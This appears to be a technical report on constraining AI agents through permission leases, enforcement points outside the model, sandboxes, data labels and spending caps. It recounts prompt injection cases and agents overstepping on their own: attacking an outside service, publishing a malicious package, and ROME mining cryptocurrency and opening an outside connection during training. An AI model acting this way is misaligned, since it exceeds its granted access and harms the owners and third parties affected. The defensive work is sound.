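Elastic least privilege lets an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a task. In the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent starts with a small baseline and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. A separate ceiling rules out some combinations of permissions. Each extra permission is a temporary lease, which in the paper's example lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

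Holding extra permissions uses up a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all of them. The cost per minute is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful one extra permission is, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main one is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If the agent has one of these, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3 and the system refuses to grant the third.

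In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a public program. It has already read comments from strangers, so permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to read and write uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for another six, uses 93 units, including a surcharge for the second request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

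Parkinson and colleagues also simulate a prompt injection that makes the agent collect private code. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling prevents a leak by stopping the agent from publishing the code, while the budget only limits how much it can read and for how long. The authors chose the parameters to illustrate the idea and have not tested the full system.

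The ceiling would also be a problem for the shop, because its agent reads messages from strangers, sees order data and issues refunds, which is the forbidden combination. The shop would have to approve an exception for each refund, or have trusted software clean up the request and pass it to a separate session.

The ToolPrivBench experiment with privilege labels tested one part of the proposal, whether agents respond to seeing the cost assigned to a permission. The labels helped even when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. But on most models the labels mainly delayed agents' switch to a powerful tool, so an owner still needs limits that the agent can't ignore.

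### Unforeseen steps, refusals and approval requests

A common objection to narrow permissions is that agents are useful because nobody has to foresee their steps. An owner who could list every step could write an ordinary program instead, which would be cheaper and more predictable. Some developers end up with something close to such a program. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, describes a developer whose agent had become a "predefined workflow".

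But an owner can limit an agent's permissions without fixing its steps in advance. The shop's agent can still decide what to look up, what to ask the customer and whether a refund is due. AgenTRIM's results also suggest that an agent can stay useful if its owner lets it read fairly freely but restricts what it can change. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where the agent may need a permission that nobody thought to grant.

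A refusal in such a case is a false denial, and how much harm it does depends on what the agent does next. The agent may find another permitted route, ask for help or give up. Some models give up easily. In the tool-label experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without extra instructions. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received a temporary error and stopped to report the problem. This was safe, but a second try would have worked. Completion rose to 32.0% with instructions to use the least privilege and to retry tools at the same level.

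Owners can avoid some false denials by letting the agent ask a person, but people tire of being asked. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure doesn't show how many requests deserved approval, but people who approve almost everything may stop reading the requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to grant broad, lasting permissions just to avoid being asked again.

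PAuth reduces this burden by asking the user to approve the whole task instead of each tool call. Of its 100 test tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

Another way is to match the check to the risk. The shop could allow order lookups automatically, have its server check refunds up to $50, and send larger refunds to a manager. Someone still has to write these rules, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* points out that a mistake in them can create a vulnerability or break the agent.

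It is hard to say which method best balances security and usability, because researchers measure different things. The PAuth study counts approval requests, while the AgenTRIM study measures completed tasks and delay. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests should report false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Least autonomy

Suppose the shop adds a second agent that approves refunds above $50. The support agent can't approve a $500 refund, and the approving agent can't pay one. But the approving agent relies on case notes that the support agent writes. If those notes are wrong, the two agents can together pay out $500 that the shop doesn't owe.

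Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is not enough when agents can act through other agents. A review of each agent's permissions can miss that an agent may approve or trigger something it can't do itself. Parisel proposes a complementary rule, least autonomy, which also counts what an agent could do through others.

The method represents a company as a tree, with departments as branches and resources such as files and accounts as leaves. Two agents may be linked if one can write something that the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. The link counts only if their actions are far enough apart. The distance between two actions a and b is:

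d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is between 1 and 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. Each extra level divides the distance by four, so two actions in the same team score much lower than two in different departments.

A system must then meet three conditions. The actions an agent can take, directly or through agents it influences, must stay within a set distance of each other. The owner must have authorised every link. No two agents may combine in certain harmful ways, such as one influencing the agent that approves its access.

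The point about approval is weaker than it looks, because being able to approve a refund is itself a permission that a careful review would list. Organisations also have an older rule, separation of duty, which stops one person from both requesting and approving a payment. Parisel's point about combinations is stronger, because two agents can formally satisfy this rule even when one supplies all the evidence for the other's decision, and reviewing agents one at a time won't reveal this.

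The formula could still miss the shop's problem. Distance measures how far apart two resources are in the company, not how much harm the actions could do. In Parisel's example, a link counts if it scores at least 0.21875, the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering. Two actions within Finance can't score more than 0.0625. If the shop also set its threshold at the distance between departments, it would ignore the link between two refund agents in the same support team. It could lower the threshold, but would then have more links to review.

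The theory is supported only by an invented example and has not been tested in a real company. An owner can apply its central idea without the formula by listing, for each agent that approves something, which people and agents can write the information it reads. In the shop, the approving agent should get the facts from the order database instead of relying on the support agent's notes.

### Developers, deployers and cloud platforms

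The shop probably didn't build its agent and may not own the servers that run it, so several organisations have to share the job of setting its permissions. The agent's developer should tie permissions to the current task, rule out some actions entirely and build in a check before each tool call. The shop, as the deployer, knows its own business, so it should set the $50 limit, decide which actions need fresh approval and make sure the agent doesn't have unnecessary access to the machine it runs on. The cloud platform should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

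The developer, the deployer and the platform share the work on identity in a similar way. The developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the deployer manages them and withdraws them when they are no longer needed. The platform can tie each credential to the environment where the agent runs, so that it works only there.

A company that controls the whole product should also enforce the isolation. The developers of open-source agents such as OpenClaw can't do this for everyone, because they don't control where people install the agents. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer is its deployer, and may be the only person able to restrict it.

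## Enforcing the limits outside the model

An online shop that wants to limit its support agent to refunds of $50 can write the limit in the agent's prompt, or it can have separate software refuse any larger refund. Only the software enforces the limit, because a rule in the prompt just influences what the model proposes, and later text can outweigh it. The software checks the amount itself, so it refuses a $900 refund whatever the model has read.

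*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted computer user whose requests the operating system has to check. It describes the instruction files of OpenClaw-style agents as suggestions, because only the model applies the security rules in them. Many agents have no stronger protection. According to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), most current agent software runs the model's tool calls without first passing them through a common checkpoint. Logging the calls afterwards helps investigators but can't prevent the harm.

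Owners should still write the limit in the prompt, because an agent that knows the limit will probably propose fewer calls that the software has to refuse.

### The three requirements of a reference monitor

An enforcement point for tool calls is a kind of reference monitor, which is a 1970s term for the part of a system that controls access to a protected resource. A reference monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify.

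"Always invoked" means that every tool call must pass through the enforcement point to reach its target. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the necessary credentials only to the enforcement point. If the agent then finds an unchecked connection to the payment server, the server will refuse its request because the agent has no credential.

"Tamper-proof" means the agent can't change the software that enforces the limits, its rules or the facts it relies on. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four controlled file access and processed incoming text at the same privilege level, so a fault in the text processing could also affect the access check. Some of these agents can also modify their own code, so a check inside that code offers little protection. The enforcement point should run as a separate program, under an account the agent can't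 use.

Finally, people must be able to examine the whole mechanism and establish that it works. An engineer can test a $50 limit with refunds of $49, $50 and $51, but a language model might receive too many different texts to test them all. A model that judges tool calls, like the one in AgenTRIM, can add protection but shouldn't be the only barrier to an irreversible action.

### One call through the enforcement point

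Suppose a customer's lamp arrives broken and the support agent proposes a refund of $30. The enforcement point handles the call in five steps:

1. Identify the agent. The software takes the agent's identity and the customer's session from the authenticated connection, and ignores anything the model has written about who approved the refund.
2. Check the tool and its arguments. The order must belong to this customer, refunds on it must total no more than $50, and the money must go to the original card.
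3. Attach a credential. The software obtains a token that covers only this refund and expires within minutes. The model never receives the token, so it can't copy it into a message or a memory entry.
4. Execute the call. The payment server verifies the token and makes the payment, and the enforcement point returns the confirmation to the harness.
5. Log the call, with its exact arguments, the rule that allowed it and the result. If the software writes the first part of the entry before the payment, a crash will still leave a trace.

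The request must not change between the check and the payment. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system that ensures this by separating the software that approves a call from the software that executes it. In their example, an agent wants to email an invoice to a manager. A trusted gateway collects everything that defines the request, ρ, and computes a fingerprint of it, h:

ρ = (action, caller, session, inputs, context)

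h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ))

Canon writes the request in a fixed format. HMAC, a standard function, then computes a fingerprint from the request and a secret key, k, which the agent doesn't have. The policy engine approves only the request with that fingerprint. Before sending the email, a separate executor recomputes the fingerprint from the request it receives. If the recipient has changed, the fingerprints won't match and the executor will reject the request. It also rejects approvals that have expired or already been used.

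In Ma and Schmid's tests, the executor refused all 25 forged, altered or reused requests and accepted all four legitimate ones.

SecureClaw also keeps the invoice away from the model. The gateway stores the document and gives the model a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. The executor replaces the reference with the document only when it sends the email. Otherwise, the agent could copy the document into a message to another agent, and blocking the email would not undo that leak. In a small test, data leaked through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked runs without this protection and in none with it.

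### When the check itself fails

If a policy engine crashes, times out or receives a call it can't interpret, the enforcement point should refuse the call. Engineers call this failing closed. SecureClaw's executor does this, refusing a call if any of its checks fails.

If the default were to allow the call, an outage of the policy engine would remove every limit at once. The owner might not notice, because the agent would keep working. Agents can also cause outages, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a shared package service so heavily that it failed. Under that default, an agent that overloaded the policy engine, even by accident, would remove its own limits.

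Refusal delays legitimate work, but the shop can more easily pay a refund an hour late than recover a wrong one. Where a delay could be dangerous, the owner should have a person ready to take over.

The agent also needs a safe way to continue. SecureClaw sends it a fixed message with a suggestion, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. In a sample of 50 tasks under attack, these messages raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

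### Sandboxing

An enforcement point can check the amount of a refund, but it can't predict everything a program will do. If an agent has a tool for running code, the enforcement point may check only the call that runs a program, which can then open files and contact servers without further approval. A sandbox limits which files and servers the program can reach.

The sandbox should contain only the files the task needs, and the agent should be able to change only those it has to edit. Credentials, the sandbox's settings and the enforcement point's rules should be kept outside the sandbox. Programs should run without administrator rights and have no access to processes outside the sandbox. A container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier.

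Outbound network access should be off by default, with exceptions for named destinations. The exceptions also need to distinguish downloads from uploads. An agent may have to download software from a public registry, but a rule against uploads would have prevented Claude Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package there.

Agents in separate sandboxes with no direct connection can still exchange information through a shared service, such as a package store, cache, message queue or log server, if one can write something there that the other can read. If the service can reach the internet, it may also give the agents a route out, as happened at OpenAI.

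To find these connections, an owner can list every service each sandbox can reach. The list should show which agents can write to each service, which can read from it and which networks it can contact. The owner can then give each agent its own copy of a service or make the service read-only. A package store needs no live internet connection if trusted software loads approved packages in advance, and a separate firewall can block any connection the store attempts.

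The enforcement point is often a shared service that may hold credentials for hundreds of agents. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw's guarantees no longer hold if its gateway or executor is compromised. Running separate copies of the service for different departments would limit the damage from such a compromise.

Some products put a sandbox around an existing agent. Pirch and colleagues tested one of them, Nvidia's NemoClaw, along with three other agents. They found that several protections across the four failed in practice, and that running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. An owner should therefore test a sandbox before using it, by trying to open a forbidden file, load an outside web page and write to each shared service.

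### Labels that follow the data

As Fernandez (2026) points out in *Agent Control Protocol*, an enforcement point that checks each call in isolation misses composed escalation, in which individually permitted calls together exceed the intended scope. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and copies them to anything derived from it. The labels in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) record who may see the data (confidentiality) and which sources influenced it (integrity).

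In the earlier example of composed escalation, a support agent emailed a summary of customers' complaints to an outside address. With two confidentiality levels, "public" and the stricter "customer data", these rules would have stopped it:

label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ …

An email may leave only if label(output) ≤ clearance(recipient)

The symbol ⊔ means the strictest label among the inputs, so the summary inherits the label "customer data" from the records. An outside address is cleared only for "public" data. The enforcement point therefore blocks the email, even though the agent is allowed to read the records and to send email.

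Integrity labels, which mark how trustworthy each piece of data is, protect against bad values as well as bad instructions. A value gets the label of its least trusted source, so an account number from a stranger's message is labelled untrusted. The payment tool can then refuse it, even if the agent has copied it through several documents.

Language models make the tracking difficult. An engineer can often trace which inputs affected a result in an ordinary program, but a model processes its whole input together, so a cautious system has to assume that each output depends on everything the model has read. After the agent opens one customer record, even an email it writes about the shop's opening hours counts as customer data. This spread of strict labels is called label creep.

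*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents, without real models. Each simulated task had 20 tool calls. The study measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label, since a strict policy might block them.

Sensitive labels spread further when every message passed through a central coordinator, because the coordinator picked up the labels and passed them to other agents. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, this layout put about 5 percentage points more calls under a sensitive label than one with only the direct links the task needed. More direct links reduced the spread but gave the owner more to monitor. Linking every pair among n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

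Putting the sensitive tools in a few dedicated agents helped in every layout. For example, the shop could let one agent read customer records and another answer general questions. No layout eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

SecureClaw's summaries are a form of declassification. Fixed rules keep at most eight fields or items at each level of a record, shorten long text and replace details such as account numbers with tokens. Someone still has to decide which fields the model may see. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that proof of origin could help with integrity labels. Signed documentation, for example, would then face fewer restrictions than an anonymous web page. The paper recommends using labels alongside least privilege.

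### CaMeL and later systems

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request, without access to the emails or web pages the agent will read. A quarantined model extracts information from that untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the policies.

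If a user asks CaMeL to pay an invoice, the privileged model might plan to read the invoice, extract the amount and account, and make the payment. An instruction in the invoice to delete the user's files can't add a deletion to that plan.

The invoice can still affect values in the plan, such as the account number. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which CaMeL made the planned call but gave the wrong person access to a house, because the person's ID came from an untrusted message. A policy requiring the ID to come from a trusted source would have stopped this, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request, which said the ID was in the message.

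Later systems try to block fewer legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents Randori, a system that allows endorsement, an explicit decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. The paper reports that some tasks depend on this. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps an agent recover after a refusal and continue with the rest of its task. Each exception needs its own rule, because an agent that could endorse any value would have no effective limit.

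### Mandatory access control over agents and tools

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every user and program, and none of them can override it. SEAgent, a framework Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, applies this idea to agents. It labels the tools, agents and databases, then checks the path information takes between them.

Each tool has five labels, which describe what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents have a label for trustworthiness, and databases have labels for trustworthiness and privacy.

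During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of who has called or sent information to whom. Suppose a user installs a search agent from an unverified source, and it asks the user's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The graph then contains this path:

search agent → smart-lock agent → unlock door

One SEAgent rule stops an unverified agent from reaching any tool above low sensitivity, whether directly or through other agents. The lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to open the door, but SEAgent still blocks its call because the request came from an unverified agent. Another rule blocks email after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data, which can stop a composed escalation.

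These broad rules can also block ordinary work. If the shop's agent used an email tool to read customers' complaints, the rule against acting on untrusted outside text would stop it from issuing refunds. The shop would need to exempt refunds within its limits.

Agents can exceed their permissions without being prompted by outside input, although Ji and colleagues assume they do so only when prompted. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without an attacker directing them, and an agent at AISI tried to get malicious code into a public project. In the ToolPrivBench tests, temporary errors were enough to make agents choose more powerful tools than they needed.

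The assumption affects what SEAgent blocks, because three of its four published rules apply only if the path begins with an untrusted source. If an agent chooses an administrator's tool after an ordinary error, the path may contain only the user, the agent and the tool. None of those three rules would match, and SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule.

An owner could fix this by adding rules that cover powerful tools no matter what started the task, and by refusing any call that no rule allows. Refusing by default also makes mistakes easier to find. One of the published rules misspells the label "integrity" as "integrality". The error is probably only in the paper, since the tests blocked the attacks. But in a live system that allows calls by default, that mistake could disable a rule without anyone noticing. In a system that refuses by default, a similar mistake would block legitimate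 work, and users would complain.

SEAgent also lets users permanently allow a pattern that it has flagged. This reduces repeated confirmation requests but makes the policy less mandatory. In a company, an administrator should approve such exceptions.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Owners often use agents built on several platforms, each with its own way of intercepting tool calls. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let owners use the same safety policies on different platforms. It defines how platforms should provide hooks, which are points where outside software can intervene, and how policies can work through them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that the standard, previously a separate project, had been donated to OWASP. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a different project with the same initials.

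In a draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard, the platform reports events to separate software called a Guardian Agent. The draft defines 16 hooks of its own for these reports. Every conforming system must report the start and end of a session, the message or event that triggers the agent, each tool call and its result, and the agent's response. Other hooks cover memory and compaction, which summarizes long histories. A Guardian could use the compaction hooks to check that a summary still contains instructions such as Summer Yue's request not to delete anything without approval.

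The Guardian can allow, deny or modify an action, ask for approval, or defer the decision. In an example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a closely related project, an agent requests every field of every customer record, and the Guardian modifies the query to return only the ID numbers and names of 100 customers. The agent should be told that the result is incomplete, or it may report 100 customers as the total.

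The standard provides a common format, but the owner still has to write good policies and block other routes to the tools. A hook in the harness can't enforce a policy if the agent can change the harness or call a tool without going through it. Keeping the credentials in a separate executor, as SecureClaw does, protects against both.

### Judging an enforcement layer

An owner can compare enforcement layers by the attacks they prevent, the legitimate actions they block, the burden they put on users, the delay they add and the quality of their audit records.

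A test of an enforcement layer has to separate the layer's effect from the model's own resistance to attacks, because the layer has nothing to block if the model ignores a malicious instruction. *APPA* leaves out AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, both CaMeL and the paper's own system resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tests even with their policies off. Those results support the two systems' designs, but they don't show that the policies added any protection.

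*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a better test, in which the tester inserts the harmful call directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. The test is also useful for failures without an attacker, because the enforcement point must refuse the call whatever caused it.

False denials show up as ordinary tasks that the agent can no longer complete. The published results vary widely:

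| System | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, tested by Ma and Schmid | AgentDojo | 0.6%, down from 31.5% | 60.8%, down from 70.1% |
| CaMeL, tested in *Language-Based Agent Control* | AgentDojo, Slack | 0 of 105 | 7 of 21 with policies on, as cited in *The LLMbda Calculus* |
| CaMeL, rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* | AgentDojo, banking | Not compared here | 37.5% with policies on; Randori completed about twice as many |
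| The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* | AgentDojo, Slack | 0 of 105 | 8 of 21, down from 15 with policies off |
| *APPA* | Bench-Corp | 0 of 600 | 176 to 180 of 200, depending on the model |
| SEAgent, tested by Ji and colleagues | AgentDojo | 0%, down from 39.1% | Measured on other tasks |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models and tasks differ, and researchers with competing systems ran the CaMeL tests. SecureClaw's main results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Even so, strict flow policies clearly stopped agents from completing many tasks in these tests.

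All four successful attacks on SecureClaw used actions that its policy allowed, but with the wrong recipient or object. These were specification failures, so a stronger executor would not have stopped them.

On its separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent had no false denials in tasks that used one or two tools and a false denial rate of 5.13% in longer ones. There were two false denials, both after a Wikipedia search. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit most of its pages, so this would also remove protection against malicious edits. Their tests with several agents ran without the security rules, so they can't show how much work the rules would block there.

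A system that limits an agent can seem to block few tasks if it asks the user to approve everything. *Bounded Agents* therefore counts completed tasks twice, once with every approval request refused and once with simulated approvals. An owner should also count the approval requests.

Delay is usually a smaller problem. SEAgent's policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds and SecureClaw's about 15, while a model call takes roughly 500 to 2,000. Additional model calls add more delay. With SEAgent's memory component on, tasks with one tool took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that some methods of tracking information flow also add substantial delay, particularly those that run a task several times.

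The audit record should cover both refused and successful calls, with the exact arguments, the rule applied, the policy version and any human approval. Any later change to the record should be detectable. The draft Agent Control Standard links each log entry to earlier ones through a hash, a fingerprint of the data, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. However, the basic version only recommends including a fingerprint of the request. An owner who may have to prove that an agent requested $30 and not $300 should require the optional audit profile, which makes that fingerprint mandatory.

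## Capping rate, spending and repetition

An enforcement point that limits refunds to $50 per order will still allow a thousand refunds if each is for a different order. The online shop's support agent could attempt that many if, for example, a model update led it to treat every delivery question as a complaint. The shop therefore also needs to limit how many refunds the agent can pay. MITRE lists the lack of such a limit as weakness CWE-799.

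Agents can repeat an action many times before anyone notices. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes Peter Steinberger's use of coding agents. A team of three ran about 100 agents, which made 7.6 million requests to OpenAI's models in 30 days, or almost three a second. This use was authorised, but three people could not have reviewed each request.

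### The token-bucket rule

A token bucket is a common way to limit a rate. The bucket holds up to b permits, and each action uses one. Software adds permits at a steady rate, r, until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the software delays or refuses the action. Engineers call the permits tokens, but these are unrelated to a language model's tokens, which are pieces of text.

The bucket has at most b permits at the start and gains at most r·t more in time t. Therefore:

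actions in time t ≤ b + r·t

Suppose the shop sets b to 10 and r to 30 an hour, and a fault goes unnoticed for two hours. At most 10 + 30 × 2 = 70 refunds go through, costing $3,500 at $50 each. Without a cap, an agent that paid one refund every two seconds would pay 3,600 refunds, costing $180,000.

The rate cap still lets the loss grow for as long as nobody notices. A budget sets a fixed total, such as $2,000 a day. The table shows the greatest possible loss within one day:

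| Time before anyone notices | No cap, one refund every two seconds | Rate cap | Rate cap and a $2,000 daily budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $15,000 | $750 | $750 |
| 2 hours | $180,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| 12 hours | $1,080,000 | $18,500 | $2,000 |

The shop can also set the rate based on the loss it is willing to accept. To lose no more than $2,000 in two hours, it can allow 40 refunds, so with a burst of 10 the rate can be at most 15 an hour. But the lower rate also affects honest customers. If a faulty batch of lamps leads to 45 genuine complaints in an hour, a rate of 30 lets through 40 refunds, while a rate of 15 lets through only 25. The agent should pass the rest to a manager instead of rejecting them.

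Someone could also use up the permits with false complaints, leaving none for other customers. Adding a smaller cap for each customer makes this harder.

### Budgets for tokens and money

One OpenClaw user reported that an agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and "burned ~2M tokens in 6 hours". Akhond and colleagues include the post in their study but did not verify it. At the reported rate, a budget of 200,000 tokens would have stopped the agent automatically after about 36 minutes.

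The loop may not have cost much, since two million tokens cost less than $5 at Steinberger's average price of about $2.16 per million. Other models can cost far more, and other loops have run up much larger bills. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from public bug reports, including one user's unintended bill of about $2,150. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. The collection can't show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly for having had such problems.

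A cap on the number of model calls does not reliably limit their cost. The harness sends the history with each call, so later calls usually have longer inputs. If the history starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 500 with each call, the inputs to 100 calls total almost 2.7 million tokens, compared with 200,000 if the history stayed the same length.

Khan tested this with an agent in a retry loop and a budget of two cents. Three popular agent frameworks that limited the number of steps all exceeded the budget in each of 30 runs. Two tools that tracked money did no better, because they added up the cost only after each call had returned. Khan's own software checked the budget before each call and never exceeded it. The runs were nearly identical, so they show how the tools work but don't measure how often the tools fail.

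To check in advance, the software reserves the most that the next call could cost. It allows the call only if:

spent + reserved for calls in progress + maximum cost of the next call ≤ budget

When the call finishes, the software charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, also covers calls whose outcome is unclear, for example because a connection broke. It charges the full reservation for these calls unless it has a better measurement.

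Reservations tie up money that the agent may not need. Khan's default estimates were four to six times the actual cost. Estimates can also be too low for models that reason in hidden text before they answer, because providers charge for that text and the usual limit on output may not cover it. An owner who uses such a model should also set a spending limit with the provider.

The maximum cost of a refund is its amount, so the shop can put dollars in the bucket instead of permits. A bucket of $500 that refills at $1,500 an hour has the same worst case as before, but allows 100 refunds of $5 in a burst instead of 10. This suits the shop if its main concern is money. A cap on the number of actions is better for messages, because the fiftieth unwanted email does harm even though it costs almost nothing to send.

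### Retries and loops

Many runaway agents are retrying something that failed. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could continue indefinitely. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, and the most common type was a retry without a limit. Other methods found seven loops that their tool had missed, so the true number is higher. The study examined code rather than running agents, so the results don't show how often such loops continue indefinitely in practice.

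A virtual assistant that Nvidia published contains a loop with no retry limit. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, repeating this until it gets a usable reply.

Some of the frameworks these projects use have built-in limits on steps or turns, but a limit only works if it covers the path that repeats. In another project, a stop command ended an inner loop while the outer loop kept calling the model. Hou and colleagues recommend a turn limit for every run, a cap and a timeout for every retry, and a maximum size for the history.

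Retry limits at different levels multiply. If the harness tries a call three times, the tool makes three attempts for each of those, and the payment software behind it makes three for each of the tool's attempts, one request can become 27. Letting only one level retry is safer. Banning retries would be too strict, because many errors are temporary, as they were in the ToolPrivBench tests.

Retrying a payment carries another risk. The bank may have paid the refund, but the confirmation may have been lost on the way back. If the harness sends the request again, the customer could get the money twice. A single-use request identifier prevents this:

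1. The harness creates an identifier for the refund before the first attempt.
2. It sends the same identifier with every retry.
3. The payment server records the identifier together with the result.
4. If the identifier arrives again, the server returns the recorded result and makes no new payment.

The harness has to create the identifier, because a model that proposes the same refund again might write a new one. The identifier prevents one request from running twice, but it won't stop an agent from making forty separate requests, each with its own identifier. The shop still needs the limit on each order to prevent that.

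Loop detection can stop a stuck agent well before it reaches a budget limit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose harness computes a fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and arguments. The harness compares the fingerprints of the last 20 calls and detects a loop within three repetitions. The developers added this after seeing agents repeatedly call the same tool with identical arguments, for example to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier limits took effect only after many more steps.

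Exact fingerprints miss loops whose arguments change slightly. For example, refunds for a thousand different orders would have a thousand different fingerprints. The method can also flag legitimate repetition, such as checking every minute whether a long job has finished. Loop detection is therefore useful alongside a hard cap, but can't replace one. The coding agent also has a limit on its total number of steps.

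### When an agent can start other agents

A cap on each agent doesn't limit the total loss if agents can start any number of others. Suppose the shop gives every agent its own bucket of 10 refunds, refilling at 30 an hour, and sub-agents inherit the refund tool. If the support agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, there are 13 agents. Each can pay 70 refunds in two hours, so together they can pay 910, worth $45,500.

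The same problem arises without sub-agents if the shop counts refunds separately for each conversation, because every new conversation starts with a full allowance. The overall cap should apply to the account that pays the refunds, and the count should persist when the agent restarts.

One way to limit sub-agents is to give them a share of their parent's budget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that does this. In its example, a refund agent with a budget of 10 tool calls and 50,000 tokens gives a sub-agent 4 calls and 20,000 tokens, and keeps 6 calls and 30,000 tokens. If the parent's allowance of something is limited, the sub-agent's must be too. The library also has to reject negative allowances, which an early version didn't check for.

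*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, deducts each sub-agent's spending limit from its parent's remaining budget. It also requires a person to approve every new sub-agent and limits the number of levels of sub-agents. In *Agent libOS*, a charge to one agent also counts against the budget of every agent above it. Either method keeps the whole tree of agents within the top agent's budget.

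Agents can also share one budget, but then the software has to check the budget and reserve money in a single step. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, and each model call cost 23. In one version, all three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so every check passed and together they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. In another version, a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share, and the total never exceeded 60.

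Dividing the budget avoids this race, but can leave money that no agent can use. When Khan split the 60 units into three shares of 20, no sub-agent could start, because each call had to reserve 31. With the shared budget and the lock, one could. A shared budget therefore uses small amounts more efficiently, as long as the lock works.

### ROME and the limits of a quota

An agent can also misuse resources without exceeding a quota. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent model from a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers.

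The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept happening, so they compared the alert times with the training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

The agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the processors provided for training. It had also opened a connection that could give an outside computer access to a server. It hadn't been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The logs are strong evidence that the agent initiated the behaviour, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

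A quota alone would not have shown whether ROME's use of the processors was legitimate, because training is supposed to use processors heavily and an hour of mining uses up a quota just as an hour of training does. *Agent libOS* makes the same point about budgets, which limit how much permitted work can run but do not give permission for it. Steinberger's agents had permission when they ran up an enormous bill. ROME used processors that the team had already provided, but it did not have permission to mine cryptocurrency on them.

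A tight quota for each task could still have reduced the waste. Unusually high use would also have been a reason to investigate, although legitimate tasks can run long. To distinguish misuse from a long legitimate task, the team needed to know which programs each task required and which outside computers it had to contact.

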